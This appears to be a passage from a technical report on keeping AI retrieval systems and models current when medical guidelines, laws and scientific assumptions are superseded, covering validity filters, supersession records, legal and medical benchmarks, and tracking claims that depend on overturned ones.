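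The first result was almost guaranteed, because the two prompts differed only in the as-of date, and replacing the activations at that date in the first layer is nearly the same as retyping it. The date's influence first reached the answer mainly through attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Many of the same heads also helped the model compare ordinary dates and check whether a number was above a threshold. This suggests that the models check validity by comparing two values, which fits their success once the prompt supplied an end date to compare. The evidence comes from 20 questions per model, all of which the model already handled correctly.

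Pushing Qwen 7B's activations towards the current answer corrected at most 2 of 14 flipped medical answers and 1 of 14 flipped legal ones, no better than pushing them in random directions.

### Flagging a document and then following it

Some models can label a document as suspect and still follow it. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues showed two small models each medical recommendation with its date and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 8B labeled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded. Of the 53 questions it could answer correctly on its own, it got 35 wrong when told to follow the same outdated advice.

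Llama's warnings were less reliable than they seem, because it also called 39 of the 87 current recommendations superseded. Qwen 7B did better, labeling 86 of the current recommendations and only 10 of the outdated ones as current. A product could use such judgments to drop any document the model does not call current. But the model may just be reacting to older dates, in which case the product would also drop old advice that still holds.

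The judgments and answers came from separate prompts, so the model's warning was not in its input when it answered. Including the warning might help, but HoH gives some reason for doubt. When Llama 70B recognised the outdated passage as outdated but failed to recognise the current one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong or misleading, compared with 4% when it classified both correctly. It may be more useful to tell a model which document to use than which one to distrust.

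### Recognising a change and applying it

A model can have the current guideline in its input and still give incomplete advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a test built from 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. In the main test, the model received the old recommendation and an excerpt from the new guideline, each with its year, and had to write the updated recommendation.

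GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. An answer recognised the change if it reflected the change's general direction. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporated the change only if it included every clinically important part, such as the patients covered, the dose and the strength of the recommendation.

The Australian advice on beta-blockers shows the difference between recognising a change and being able to apply it. A model that wrote "beta-blockers are no longer routine for everyone after a heart attack" would have recognised the change. To apply it, a doctor also needs to know which patients it covers and that withholding the drug is only an option to consider.

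| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Some gap is built into the definitions, since including every detail is harder than getting the direction right. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which encourages a model to leave things out. Consistent with this, the models were less likely to fully incorporate longer recommendations. If the excerpt lacked a detail the graders expected, the model could not have supplied it from the document.

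Qwen3 4B kept outdated guidance in only 5.9% of its answers but failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5%, so most of the incomplete answers had dropped or distorted part of the new advice. Of the 1,709 changes, 541 were new recommendations with no old one to overturn.

Replacements, where new guidance takes the place of the old, were hardest for Qwen3 4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely. It recognised 94.5% of the 73 replacements and fully incorporated 41.1%. That is a small sample, and overall the differences among the twelve types of change could be due to chance. Outdated advice remained most often when a guideline had changed how strongly it recommended something (10.7%) or extended the advice to more patients (10.6%). Much of the old text is still right in those cases, which may make the outdated part easier to miss.

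Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers, a sample that over-represented some difficult types. They judged that 277 recognised the change and 156 fully incorporated it. Of the 144 that did not fully incorporate it, 61 were clinically wrong. The other 83 were incomplete but still consistent with the new guideline, so counting every answer that falls short of full incorporation as dangerous would overstate the danger.

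Zeng and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Qwen3 4B to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and answers that kept outdated guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, as one would expect if the main problem is missing detail.

### What to put on a document

The practical rule is to label each document with both its publication date and the period in which its advice applies. A supersession record supplies that period, what replaced the advice, and how much of it was replaced. The label can also state whether the advice still applies on the as-of date. For a document about *Chevron*, it might read "On 1 December 2026, no longer applies on deference to agencies".

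Software can compare the dates and tell the model whether a document applies on the as-of date. This could help small models most, since they often failed to switch even with a stated end date, though nobody has tested it on these 50 changes. The prompt should then tell the model to use the version that applies on the as-of date rather than follow whatever document it receives.

Labelling a document with an end date nearly gave the model the answer, since it only had to compare two dates and pick one of two options. Its 50 correct switches out of 50 are therefore weak evidence that it understands when medical or legal advice expires. Gracia's labelled passages of EU law made the choice easy in the same way.

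Someone building a product wants to give the answer away. A red flag in a citator does the same for a lawyer, who still has to read the later case. But somebody has to find out when the old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues chose their 50 changes because official sources gave a clear end date, and many changes don't have one.

A label also identifies only which version applies. The model still has to fit the advice to the person asking, and even GPT-5.6 Sol left out or distorted something important in 22% of its ChronoEvo answers, although the new evidence was in its input.

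The more a model relies on labels, the more harm a wrong one can do. None of these experiments put a false end date on a document that was still valid. A model that follows end dates as closely as Qwen 72B did would probably reject good advice mislabeled as expired, so anyone who adds labels should also test what happens when some are wrong or missing.

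## Building retrieval that knows what is in force

A developer who builds a retrieval system controls its document store, the collection of texts it searches, and can keep outdated ones from reaching the model. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Attach a supersession record to every document that states an overturned claim.
2. Store the publication date, the validity interval and the date on which the system learned of any change.
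3. Read the as-of date from the user's question, or use today's date if the question gives none.
4. Remove whatever does not apply on that date, then rank the rest by relevance.
5. Keep old versions for questions about the past.
6. Show the model the status of each document, since large models handled a stated end date far better than dates alone.
7. Check each source for changes on a schedule that matches how fast it changes.

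### When a fact changed and when the system learned of it

Suppose an assistant answers questions from a store of facts about governments. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, but the store's software doesn't pick this up until 23 July. The store should then contain three entries:

| Prime minister | Valid from | Valid until | Added to the store | Withdrawn from use |
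|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer | 5 July 2024 | No end date | 5 July 2024 | 23 July 2026 |
| Starmer | 5 July 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Still in use |
| Burnham | 20 July 2026 | No end date | 23 July 2026 | Still in use |

Searches skip the withdrawn entry, but it stays on file as a record of why the assistant named Starmer on 21 July. The developer can also use it to find every answer that relied on it during those three days.

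Database engineers call the two kinds of date valid time and transaction time. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal retrieval, describes both as relatively well understood for statutes.

### Why the newest document can be the wrong one

It is easier to favour recent documents, because that requires only a publication date. One common formula halves a document's score at regular intervals:

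*score = relevance × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)*

Suppose a statute replaced an older one ten years ago and is still in force. A blog post published today repeats the repealed rule. The statute has a relevance of 0.90 and the post 0.60, and the half-life is two years:

- **Statute:** 0.90 × 0.5^(10 ÷ 2) = 0.03
- **Blog post:** 0.60 × 0.5^(0 ÷ 2) = 0.60

The post scores about 21 times as high as the statute it misstates. The statute would rank first only if the half-life were more than 17 years. A one-year-old page would then lose just 4% of its score, so the formula would barely demote pages that recent changes had made outdated.

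Ouyang and colleagues measured this trade-off with a search engine they built over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. When the engine ignored age, the top five results included a current page for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Discounting older pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated page to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current page to 70%. Of the two search models they compared, the one that found more current passages also returned more outdated ones.

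The dates in their prompts followed the example of FreshLLMs, a 2023 project by Tu Vu and colleagues that tested models on 600 questions written by hand. These dates can help a model choose between passages, but they cannot supply a page that the search missed.

Some systems use a language model to rank the results, which can introduce an unintended preference for newer text. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each query. They then added invented dates, starting with 1926 for the top passage and rising by a year with each rank, and had the models rank the passages again. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries.

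Those averages probably overstate the effect. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made them newer. Another experiment used pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. Putting an old date on the passage a model preferred and a new date on the other reversed up to 25% of the choices on average. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A simple precaution is to hide publication dates from the model that ranks the results and show them only to the model that writes the answer.

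### What a validity filter changes

A validity filter keeps a document only if:

*start ≤ as-of date < end*

Suppose the store also holds the repealed statute, which is 30 years old. Its relevance is 0.92, because it uses nearly the same words as its replacement. The table shows how each document scores for a question about today's law:

| Method | Repealed statute | Statute in force | New blog post |
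|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Two-year half-life | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Filter, all dates correct | Removed | 0.90 | Removed |
| Filter, no end date for the blog post's claim | Removed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Same, with the statute in force wrongly marked as repealed | Removed | Removed | 0.60 |

For a question about the law 15 years ago, the same filter would keep the repealed statute and remove the current one.

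The blog post is the hardest document to handle because it is new and nothing on the page shows that the rule has been repealed. The filter can remove the post only if a person or program has matched its claim to the rule's supersession record.

A wrong date does more damage in a filter than in a ranking, because a filter removes the document, while a ranking only moves it down the list, where the model may still see it. In the last row of the table, one wrong entry leaves the model with only the blog post. Ranking by date also needs reliable dates, and the gains from Ahmed and colleagues' re-ranker depended on them.

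It is therefore safer to give each document a status of "applies", "does not apply" or "unknown". The filter should remove a document only when a record gives a date and a source for it. The system can pass undated documents to the model labelled "status unknown", below any it has confirmed. If the filter removes everything, someone should check the dates.

### Tests on German and French law

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, built a system of this kind for German statutes and tested it on 312 questions. In one, the police stop a driver in a routine traffic check on 3 March 2017. The driver smells of alcohol and slurs his words, so an officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time, but would have been lawful after a change in the law took effect on 24 August 2017. The question gives the date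 of the stop but doesn't mention that the law has changed.

The software finds the date by looking for text in a date format, and a language model identifies the statute. The software then keeps only the versions of the statute's sections that were in force on that date. In one design, the software searches these for the six closest matches. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks the sections it needs. In both designs, the model then answers from the full text of the selected sections.

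This table shows how often the models reached the right legal conclusion. The recent amendments came after 1 November 2024, and the questions on older law each depended on a single provision.

| Model and questions | No documents | Web search | Date filter and text search | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendments | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendments | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
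| ChatGPT-5.2, older law | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can get right by luck, so the scores for legal reasoning are more informative. On the questions about older law, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning was fully correct 4% of the time without documents and 53% with the date filter and text search.

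The comparison with web search somewhat favours the filtered system because it searched the same collection of statutes that the researchers had used to create the questions, while the web searches had to find the right text among everything online. The researchers also tested the filter more directly by removing it on a subset of questions, and they saw "a substantial drop in accuracy", though they give no figure.

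Web search was also less reliable for older cases, scoring about 0.20 to 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 for events before 30 October 2014 than for later ones. With the date filter, the difference was not statistically significant. Search tools had a similar weakness in Guan and colleagues' medical test, where GPT-5 answered only about half of the questions about historical guidelines correctly.

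Finding the as-of date is easy when a question contains "3 March 2017" but harder when it contains "the year before the reform". A question can also contain several dates. In one of the German cases, an auditor signs off on faulty accounts in March 2020 and the company later loses €1.2 million. The auditor's liability depends on the date of the audit, not the date of the loss. The cap was €1 million at the time of the audit and is now €1.5 million. A product could have a language model choose the relevant date and display it so that the user can correct a mistake.

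Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, assembled 32,436 versions of articles from the French tax codes, dating from 1938 to 2031 and including enacted changes that do not yet apply. Article 219 shows why they needed a date filter. It set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓% in 2018 and at 25% from 2022, with three other rates in between. The surrounding text hardly changes, so a search based on similar wording cannot distinguish the versions. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) likewise argues that legal search must consider validity as well as similarity.

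The filter also has to run before the system shortens its list of results. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions. A search that took the five best matches first could return five versions of that article, all from the wrong years. Cymbler and colleagues avoid this by finding five different articles and then choosing the version of each that applied on the date in the question.

Eleven models answered 209 questions about figures in the tax code. When they could search only the current code, they gave the right article and figure 2.7% of the time, about the same as the 3.0% without documents. With the versioned collection, they did so 98.3% of the time.

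The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly result from how they chose the questions. They kept only those that no model had answered from memory in four attempts, and in all but one case the current text did not contain the answer. Most questions also named the article, which made it easier to find. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can nearly always read a figure correctly once they have the right version. The German questions also required applying a rule to a set of facts, which is probably one reason their scores were lower. None of the French questions asked for a comparison of two versions or for the law "before" a named reform.

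*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a similar index of all historical versions of 16 Chinese statutes. The system filters articles by date and shows the model the dates along with the text. It also searches the web for court interpretations and commentary.

### When a court changes the law

A court can strike down a statute or change how judges read it without altering the text. A store that tracks only amendments will miss such decisions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* calls handling them in retrieval systems "an open architectural problem".

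Access to a citator does not solve the problem by itself. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stanford-led test of three AI research assistants from the companies behind Shepard's and KeyCite. In spring 2024, the team asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research just over 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each made a false statement or cited a source that did not support their answer on more than one question in six. Westlaw's tool did so on one in three.

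These rates include every kind of error, but some answers relied on overturned law. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*'s "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool cited a different case that described the standard. No court had overturned that case, and it had a positive Shepard's symbol.

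In the main test, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule from *Arturo D.* as good law. The rule let police search a car for a driver's identification documents. The tool cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* It also described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down.

A filter that checks only whether each cited case is still good law would have missed all three errors, because the cited decisions were valid but described rules that were no longer valid. The supersession record therefore has to be attached to the passage that states the rule. For *Lopez*, the label could be "describes the *Arturo D.* rule in order to overrule it".

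Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red flag. If so, the filter removed the reader's best clue that the rule was outdated but left the rule in the answer. The system needs to check whether a case has been overruled before the model writes its answer.

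LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test, and later results for legal AI look better. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) discusses a test in which AI tools did better than a group of lawyers at legal research, but notes that the lawyers seem to have had little incentive to spend long on each question. In Alexander (2026), *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, a Thomson Reuters vice-president describes the company's own test, in which experienced attorneys reviewed its CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks. Neither test establishes how often the current Lexis and Westlaw tools repeat overturned law.

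### How often to check for changes

If a source changes every *T* days on average and the system checks it every *c* days, the stored copy will be out of date for about *c* ÷ 2 days after each change. When checks are much more frequent than changes, this gives:

*share of time out of date ≈ c ÷ (2T)*

If a price list changes once a month and is checked weekly, the stored copy is out of date for an average of 3.5 days in every 30, or about 12% of the time. Daily checks reduce this to about 2%. For a statute that changes once a year, monthly checks give about 4%. The schedule should also depend on the harm an outdated answer could do. A drug dose should be checked more often than the name of a football coach, even if both change equally often. Some changes are predictable. France amends its tax code every year through finance laws, so a developer can plan an extra check for when each one takes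 effect.

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. In a test that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about claims just before publishing fact checks on them, and again afterwards. Over the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. Most concerned fake or mislabelled images rather than claims that had once been true, but the test still shows that corrections can reach chatbots' answers quickly.

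The effect varied even among models from the same company. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself after the fact check appeared. But with an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, one Gemini model used the fact check while two others still called the picture real. Grok withdrew a false claim about what New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said, but then stated that he was not the mayor, although he had taken office in January.

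Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its count. It also tested the models through their APIs instead of the public apps. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said the test did not reflect the usual ChatGPT experience. The results are still relevant to businesses that build products on those APIs.

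### Notes that agents keep

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can keep notes about their users and projects. These notes are a small document store and go out of date like any other, for example when a user moves house or a team changes the command that runs its software tests.

If a note reads only "Lives in Leeds", the agent can't judge whether it is still true. A better note also records that the user said so on 4 March 2026. If the user later mentions having moved to Bristol, the agent should give the Leeds note an end date and add a note for Bristol. It should keep the old address because the user may need it for a tax return.

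Recency is a better guide here than in law, because what people say today about their own address normally replaces what they said last year. It still fails for temporary facts. "I'm in Lisbon this week" doesn't replace an older note of someone's home address, so the Lisbon note should expire after a week.

Users often don't announce a change. Someone who asks about schools in Bristol may have moved there, or may be helping a friend. The agent should leave the stored address as it is, mark it as uncertain, and confirm it before using it for anything important.

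Notes about a software project are easier to check, because the evidence is usually at hand. Before relying on a note that a project uses version 2 of a library, a coding agent can open the file that lists the project's libraries. If the note names that file, the agent can also recheck the note whenever the file changes.

A model may still follow an obsolete entry even when the notes are accurate, as in the cases from *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Software can reduce this risk by leaving expired notes out of the model's input unless the user asks about the past.

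## Finding the claims that depend on an overturned one

A search filter can remove a document that states an overturned rule, but other documents may still contain conclusions drawn from that rule. These dependent claims may never mention the rule, so marking it as overturned doesn't flag them. Some are now wrong and others still hold for independent reasons, so a system can't keep them all or discard them all.

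### How a citator warns about dependents

Suppose case A relies on case B, and case C later overrules B without mentioning A. No court has treated A negatively, so A would not get an ordinary flag. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* describes an orange icon for this situation, with orange brackets around the paragraphs most at risk. In another guide, Thomson Reuters explains that the icon means a case "may be undermined", so the lawyer still has to decide whether it has been.

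Citations alone cannot show which cases depend on an overturned one. A court may cite an old case only to explain history, and two cases can rest on the same point of law without either citing the other. Thomson Reuters therefore trained machine learning models to recognise cases whose points of law probably no longer hold, and to ignore similar cases that are still valid, according to *Are You Sure You’re Relying on the Most Accurate Law?*, a paid article about the product in the ABA Journal.

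The wording of such a warning matters. A different Thomson Reuters help page explains the same icon with the words "Your case is overruled", which is too strong because only a court can overrule a case. A lawyer who believed that page would abandon some cases that are still good law.

### What *Loper Bright* left standing

Courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times in forty years, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* but let the earlier rulings in agencies' favour stand under statutory stare decisis, the strong presumption that a court should keep its past reading of a statute. The Court said that a decision's reliance on *Chevron* is at best "just an argument that the precedent was wrongly decided", which is not enough to overrule the decision.

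*Chevron Stare Decisis in a Post-Loper Bright World* (Nash, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of decision made under *Chevron*. In step-one decisions, the judge found the statute clear and applied it without deferring to the agency. These decisions cite *Chevron* but do not depend on it, because the judge would reach the same result today. In step-two decisions, the judge found the statute unclear and accepted the agency's reading because it was reasonable. These decisions depended on deference and now stand only because courts respect precedent.

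The new support may not leave an agency as free to change its reading as the old one did. Under *Chevron*, an agency that had won at step two could later switch to another reasonable reading. Nash finds it unclear whether the agency can still switch, must keep the reading that the court upheld, or may choose only between that reading and the best one.

Lower courts disagree about how far the protection extends. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog reports that the Fifth and D.C. Circuits have declined to give their own statutory precedents this extra protection, while five other circuits have given it to varying degrees. According to Setzer's *The Narrow View of Chevron Stare Decisis*, the Sixth Circuit reads the protected holdings very narrowly. In September 2026, a page from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, described courts as still working out what to do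 with step-two precedents (*Yanez Piedra and Statutory Stare Decisis After Loper Bright*).

The dependents of *Chevron* therefore need different entries:

| Dependent | What supports it after *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|
| A decision that the statute was clear | The court's own reading, as before |
| A Supreme Court decision upholding a reasonable reading | Statutory stare decisis |
| An appeals court decision upholding a reasonable reading | Precedent, with a strength that varies by court |
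| A regulation that no court has reviewed | No precedent; a judge would decide what the statute means |

The category in the last row may be large. Nash quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who estimated that thousands of regulations went unchallenged, partly because *Chevron* made them hard to challenge.

Even a careful reader cannot always tell which row a decision belongs in. In one of the two cases the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright*, the appeals court had declined to say whether it reached its conclusion at step one or step two.

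### A hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Computer science has a recent example in which many claims depended on one assumption. The 3-SAT problem gives *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, said that no method could do fundamentally better:

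*time needed ≥ 2^(cn), for some fixed c > 0*

Researchers could not prove the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), but they used it to prove many conditional results, such as "if ETH is true, this other problem is also slow to solve". On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Ignoring a constant factor, the exponent in the algorithm's running time is *n* log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

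The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists some of the results conditional on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and notes that the failure of the hypothesis "doesn't mean their implications are false". One of these results is that, if ETH is true, finding the largest clique (a group whose members all know one another) among *n* people takes exponential time.

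That conditional result is still a correct theorem, since it holds whether or not ETH is true, but its conclusion is now false. We can turn the clique problem into 3-SAT by giving each person a variable that is true if they belong to the group, adding conditions that rule out each pair who don't know each other, and adding a counter for the size of the group. The counter needs only a few extra variables per person, so the total number of variables is proportional to *n*, and the new algorithm solves the problem in less than exponential time.

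Fortnow's next example, finding a clique of a fixed size *k*, has a different outcome. A program can try every group of *k* people, which takes roughly *n^k* steps. ETH implied that no method could make the exponent grow more slowly than *k*. For small *k*, the new algorithm is far slower than trying every group, so it does not disprove this bound. The bound no longer has the support of ETH, but nobody has shown it to be false.

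Many bounds also survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithm does not refute. The hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(*n*^0.99), but not every time below 2^(*cn*). The paper lists 19 sets of bounds beside their slightly weaker replacements. One set covers finding a large group of people who are all strangers to one another, which is the clique problem with linked and unlinked pairs swapped. The paper contrasts these surviving bounds with a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

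Almost nothing has changed for anyone who has to solve such problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. The report is true, but a chatbot would be wrong to tell a programmer that 3-SAT had therefore become easy.

### Recording what each claim rests on

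Sorting dependent claims correctly requires a record of what supports each one. A support set is a group of claims that together are enough to justify another claim. A claim can have several support sets, and it remains supported as long as every claim in at least one of them still holds.

The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, programs that record why a computer accepts each conclusion. Jon Doyle described one in 1979. When a reason for a conclusion failed, it looked for another before withdrawing the conclusion. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that traced each conclusion back to its basic assumptions and stored every minimal set of them that was enough to support it.

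Another refutation from October 2026 is a small example. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Most researchers believed this required about *n*² steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. Several bounds in geometry had depended on the assumption that no such method existed. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, found that some of these bounds also follow from a different assumption, about the time needed to find at least four evenly spaced numbers in a set.

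| Claim | Support sets | After A falls |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** 3SUM takes quadratic time | Assumed | False |
| **B.** Finding evenly spaced numbers takes quadratic time | Assumed | Unchanged |
| **C.** Planning a rod's path between obstacles takes quadratic time | {A} or {B, D} | Still supported |
| **D.** A faster way to plan the rod's path would also find evenly spaced numbers faster | Fischer's proof | Unchanged |
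| **E.** Finding three points on one line takes quadratic time | {A} | Unsupported |

The table leaves out the 1995 proofs that connect A to C and E, which are still correct. In symbols:

*C = A or (B and D)*

*E = A*

When A is overturned, software crosses out every support set that contains it. C loses {A} but still has {B, D}. E has no support sets left, so the software also crosses out every set that contains E, and continues in this way until nothing changes.

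Two claims that support each other would survive this procedure even after all their other support had been overturned. Doyle's system guarded against such circular support. A simple way to avoid it is to start with the claims that have direct evidence or that someone has chosen to assume, then add only what those claims support.

De Kleer's version makes it easy to see what would happen if B were overturned as well, but the lists can become very long. Twenty assumptions have 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million. A practical system would store each claim's immediate supports and trace them further only when something changes.

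The record also has to allow a claim to regain support. Fischer published the second set for C after the 3SUM refutation, so for a time C was as unsupported as E. The quadratic bound for *edit distance*, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of letters into another, also lost its support and regained it. The bound depended on a stronger relative of ETH that was refuted along with ETH, and *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives it from a new hypothesis.

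C is still only as secure as B, which nobody has proved. Support sets also fit proofs and legal rules better than medical evidence, where each trial adds some weight and no single one is enough. If a journal retracts one of ten trials behind a drug recommendation, somebody has to repeat the analysis with the other nine.

### False, unsupported or in need of review

The examples call for three labels:

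- **False:** there is evidence against the claim itself. The exponential bound for the largest clique belongs here.
- **Unsupported:** no full support set remains, but nothing shows that the claim is wrong. Fischer's method does not cover the bound for three points on a line, so it belongs here.
- **Needs review:** a support has changed, and nobody has checked what else the claim rests on. An appeals court's step-two decision belongs here until a lawyer has looked up that court's approach to precedent.

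If the list of a claim's support sets may be incomplete, "needs review" is a safer label than "unsupported", because a missing set could still support the claim. For example, "needs review" suits the bound for cliques of size *k* until a specialist has checked whether another hypothesis implies that bound.

Sometimes overturning one claim does prove another false. William Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes around 15 to 20 "3SUM-complete" problems. A program can quickly rewrite each of them as 3SUM, and 3SUM as each of them, so a faster method for 3SUM would speed up all of them and prove their quadratic bounds false. It would not help with the problem of three points on a line, because the known proof only turns 3SUM into that problem, not the reverse.

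A record should therefore note the direction of each link. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that bounds proved without any hypothesis need no such links, but these bounds are very hard to prove for general computers.

### Whether models carry a change through

A language model has no list of which claims support which others. When a developer changes one fact in the weights, the model may still state conclusions that follow from the old fact.

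Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. After an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, for example, a model should also identify Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. Other questions checked whether the edit had changed facts it should not affect. The three editing methods tested often installed the new fact but missed its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

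MQuAKE, which Zexuan Zhong and colleagues also published in 2023, uses questions that combine two to four facts. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. Before any edits, the older model GPT-J answered 43.4% of these combined questions correctly. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 97.4% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 8.1% of the questions that depended on them. The scoring was generous, since a model passed if it correctly answered any one of three wordings of a question.

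*MQuAKE-Remastered* (2025) found errors in up to 76% of the test's questions or their answers, depending on the part of the dataset and the number of edits. One cause was that an edit made for one question could change the correct answer to another. The 8.1% figure came from editing for each question separately, which avoids this source of error.

Newer editing methods do better. In *PropMEND* (2025), Liu, Durrett and Choi trained a second network to adjust each edit so that the model would also learn what follows from the edited fact. This almost doubled accuracy on the harder RippleEdits questions, but the advantage shrank considerably when both the names and the relationships were new to the second network.

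Another option is to supply the changed facts with the question. Zhong and colleagues built a system that keeps the edits in a separate store, splits a question into steps and checks each step against the store. With GPT-3 and all the edits stored together, it correctly answered 41.2% of the questions about invented changes and 85.5% of those about real ones. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to work out which of several supplied facts mattered, and the model answered 90.2% of MQuAKE questions correctly. The input already contained the relevant fact, which a real search might not find.

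All of these tests replace one answer with another, so they don't cover a claim like E, which loses its support and gets no replacement, or one like C, which should survive. Bryan Wilie and colleagues came closer to covering such cases in 2024 with Belief-R. In a typical problem of this kind, the model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It then reads that she can study there only if the library stays open, so it should no longer conclude that she will.

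About 30 models generally did poorly. Those that were better at withdrawing conclusions also tended to withdraw them when nothing relevant had changed. The models are old, but the result shows why a test needs both cases where a conclusion should be withdrawn and cases where it should be kept. A developer could give a model the five claims above, say that A has been overturned and ask about the rest. A model that keeps both C and E has missed a consequence, and one that drops both has discarded a claim that still has support.

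### The cost of doubting too much

Citations are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence that a work depends on the claim it cites. In Gracia's small sample of works that cited retracted papers, marking every work as doubtful would have been wrong for more than a third of them.

The error grows at each step. Suppose every claim has ten others that cite it, and only one of the ten really depends on it. Three steps from an overturned claim, the software would have marked:

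*10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 claims*

Only three of these would have lost their support. A reader who kept finding that marked claims were still supported would soon ignore all the marks, including the three correct ones.

A better procedure is to mark only the claims that directly depend on the overturned one as "needs review", and to continue only from those that a reviewer finds have lost their support. In the same example, the reviewer checks ten claims, finds one that has lost its support, checks the ten that cite it, and so on. That takes 30 checks instead of 1,110 and finds the same three claims. The drawback is that if the reviewer wrongly clears a claim at the first step, the claims that depend on it are never checked, so a second reviewer should check claims about drug doses or criminal penalties.

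Someone also has to record each claim's supports, which is easiest where people already state them. A paper that assumes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) normally names it in the theorem, and a judge normally cites the precedent. A hospital protocol or a company manual may give no reasons. Software can suggest likely supports for these, but someone should review the suggestions before deciding whether a claim still holds.

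## When the thing that changed is a norm

For a norm, the authority field of a supersession record is often hard to fill in. Some changes have a recognised body behind them, while others have several or none:

| Norm | Who announced a change | What a record can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Classing homosexuality as a mental disorder | The American Psychiatric Association in 1973, the World Health Organization in 1990 | One entry for each diagnostic manual |
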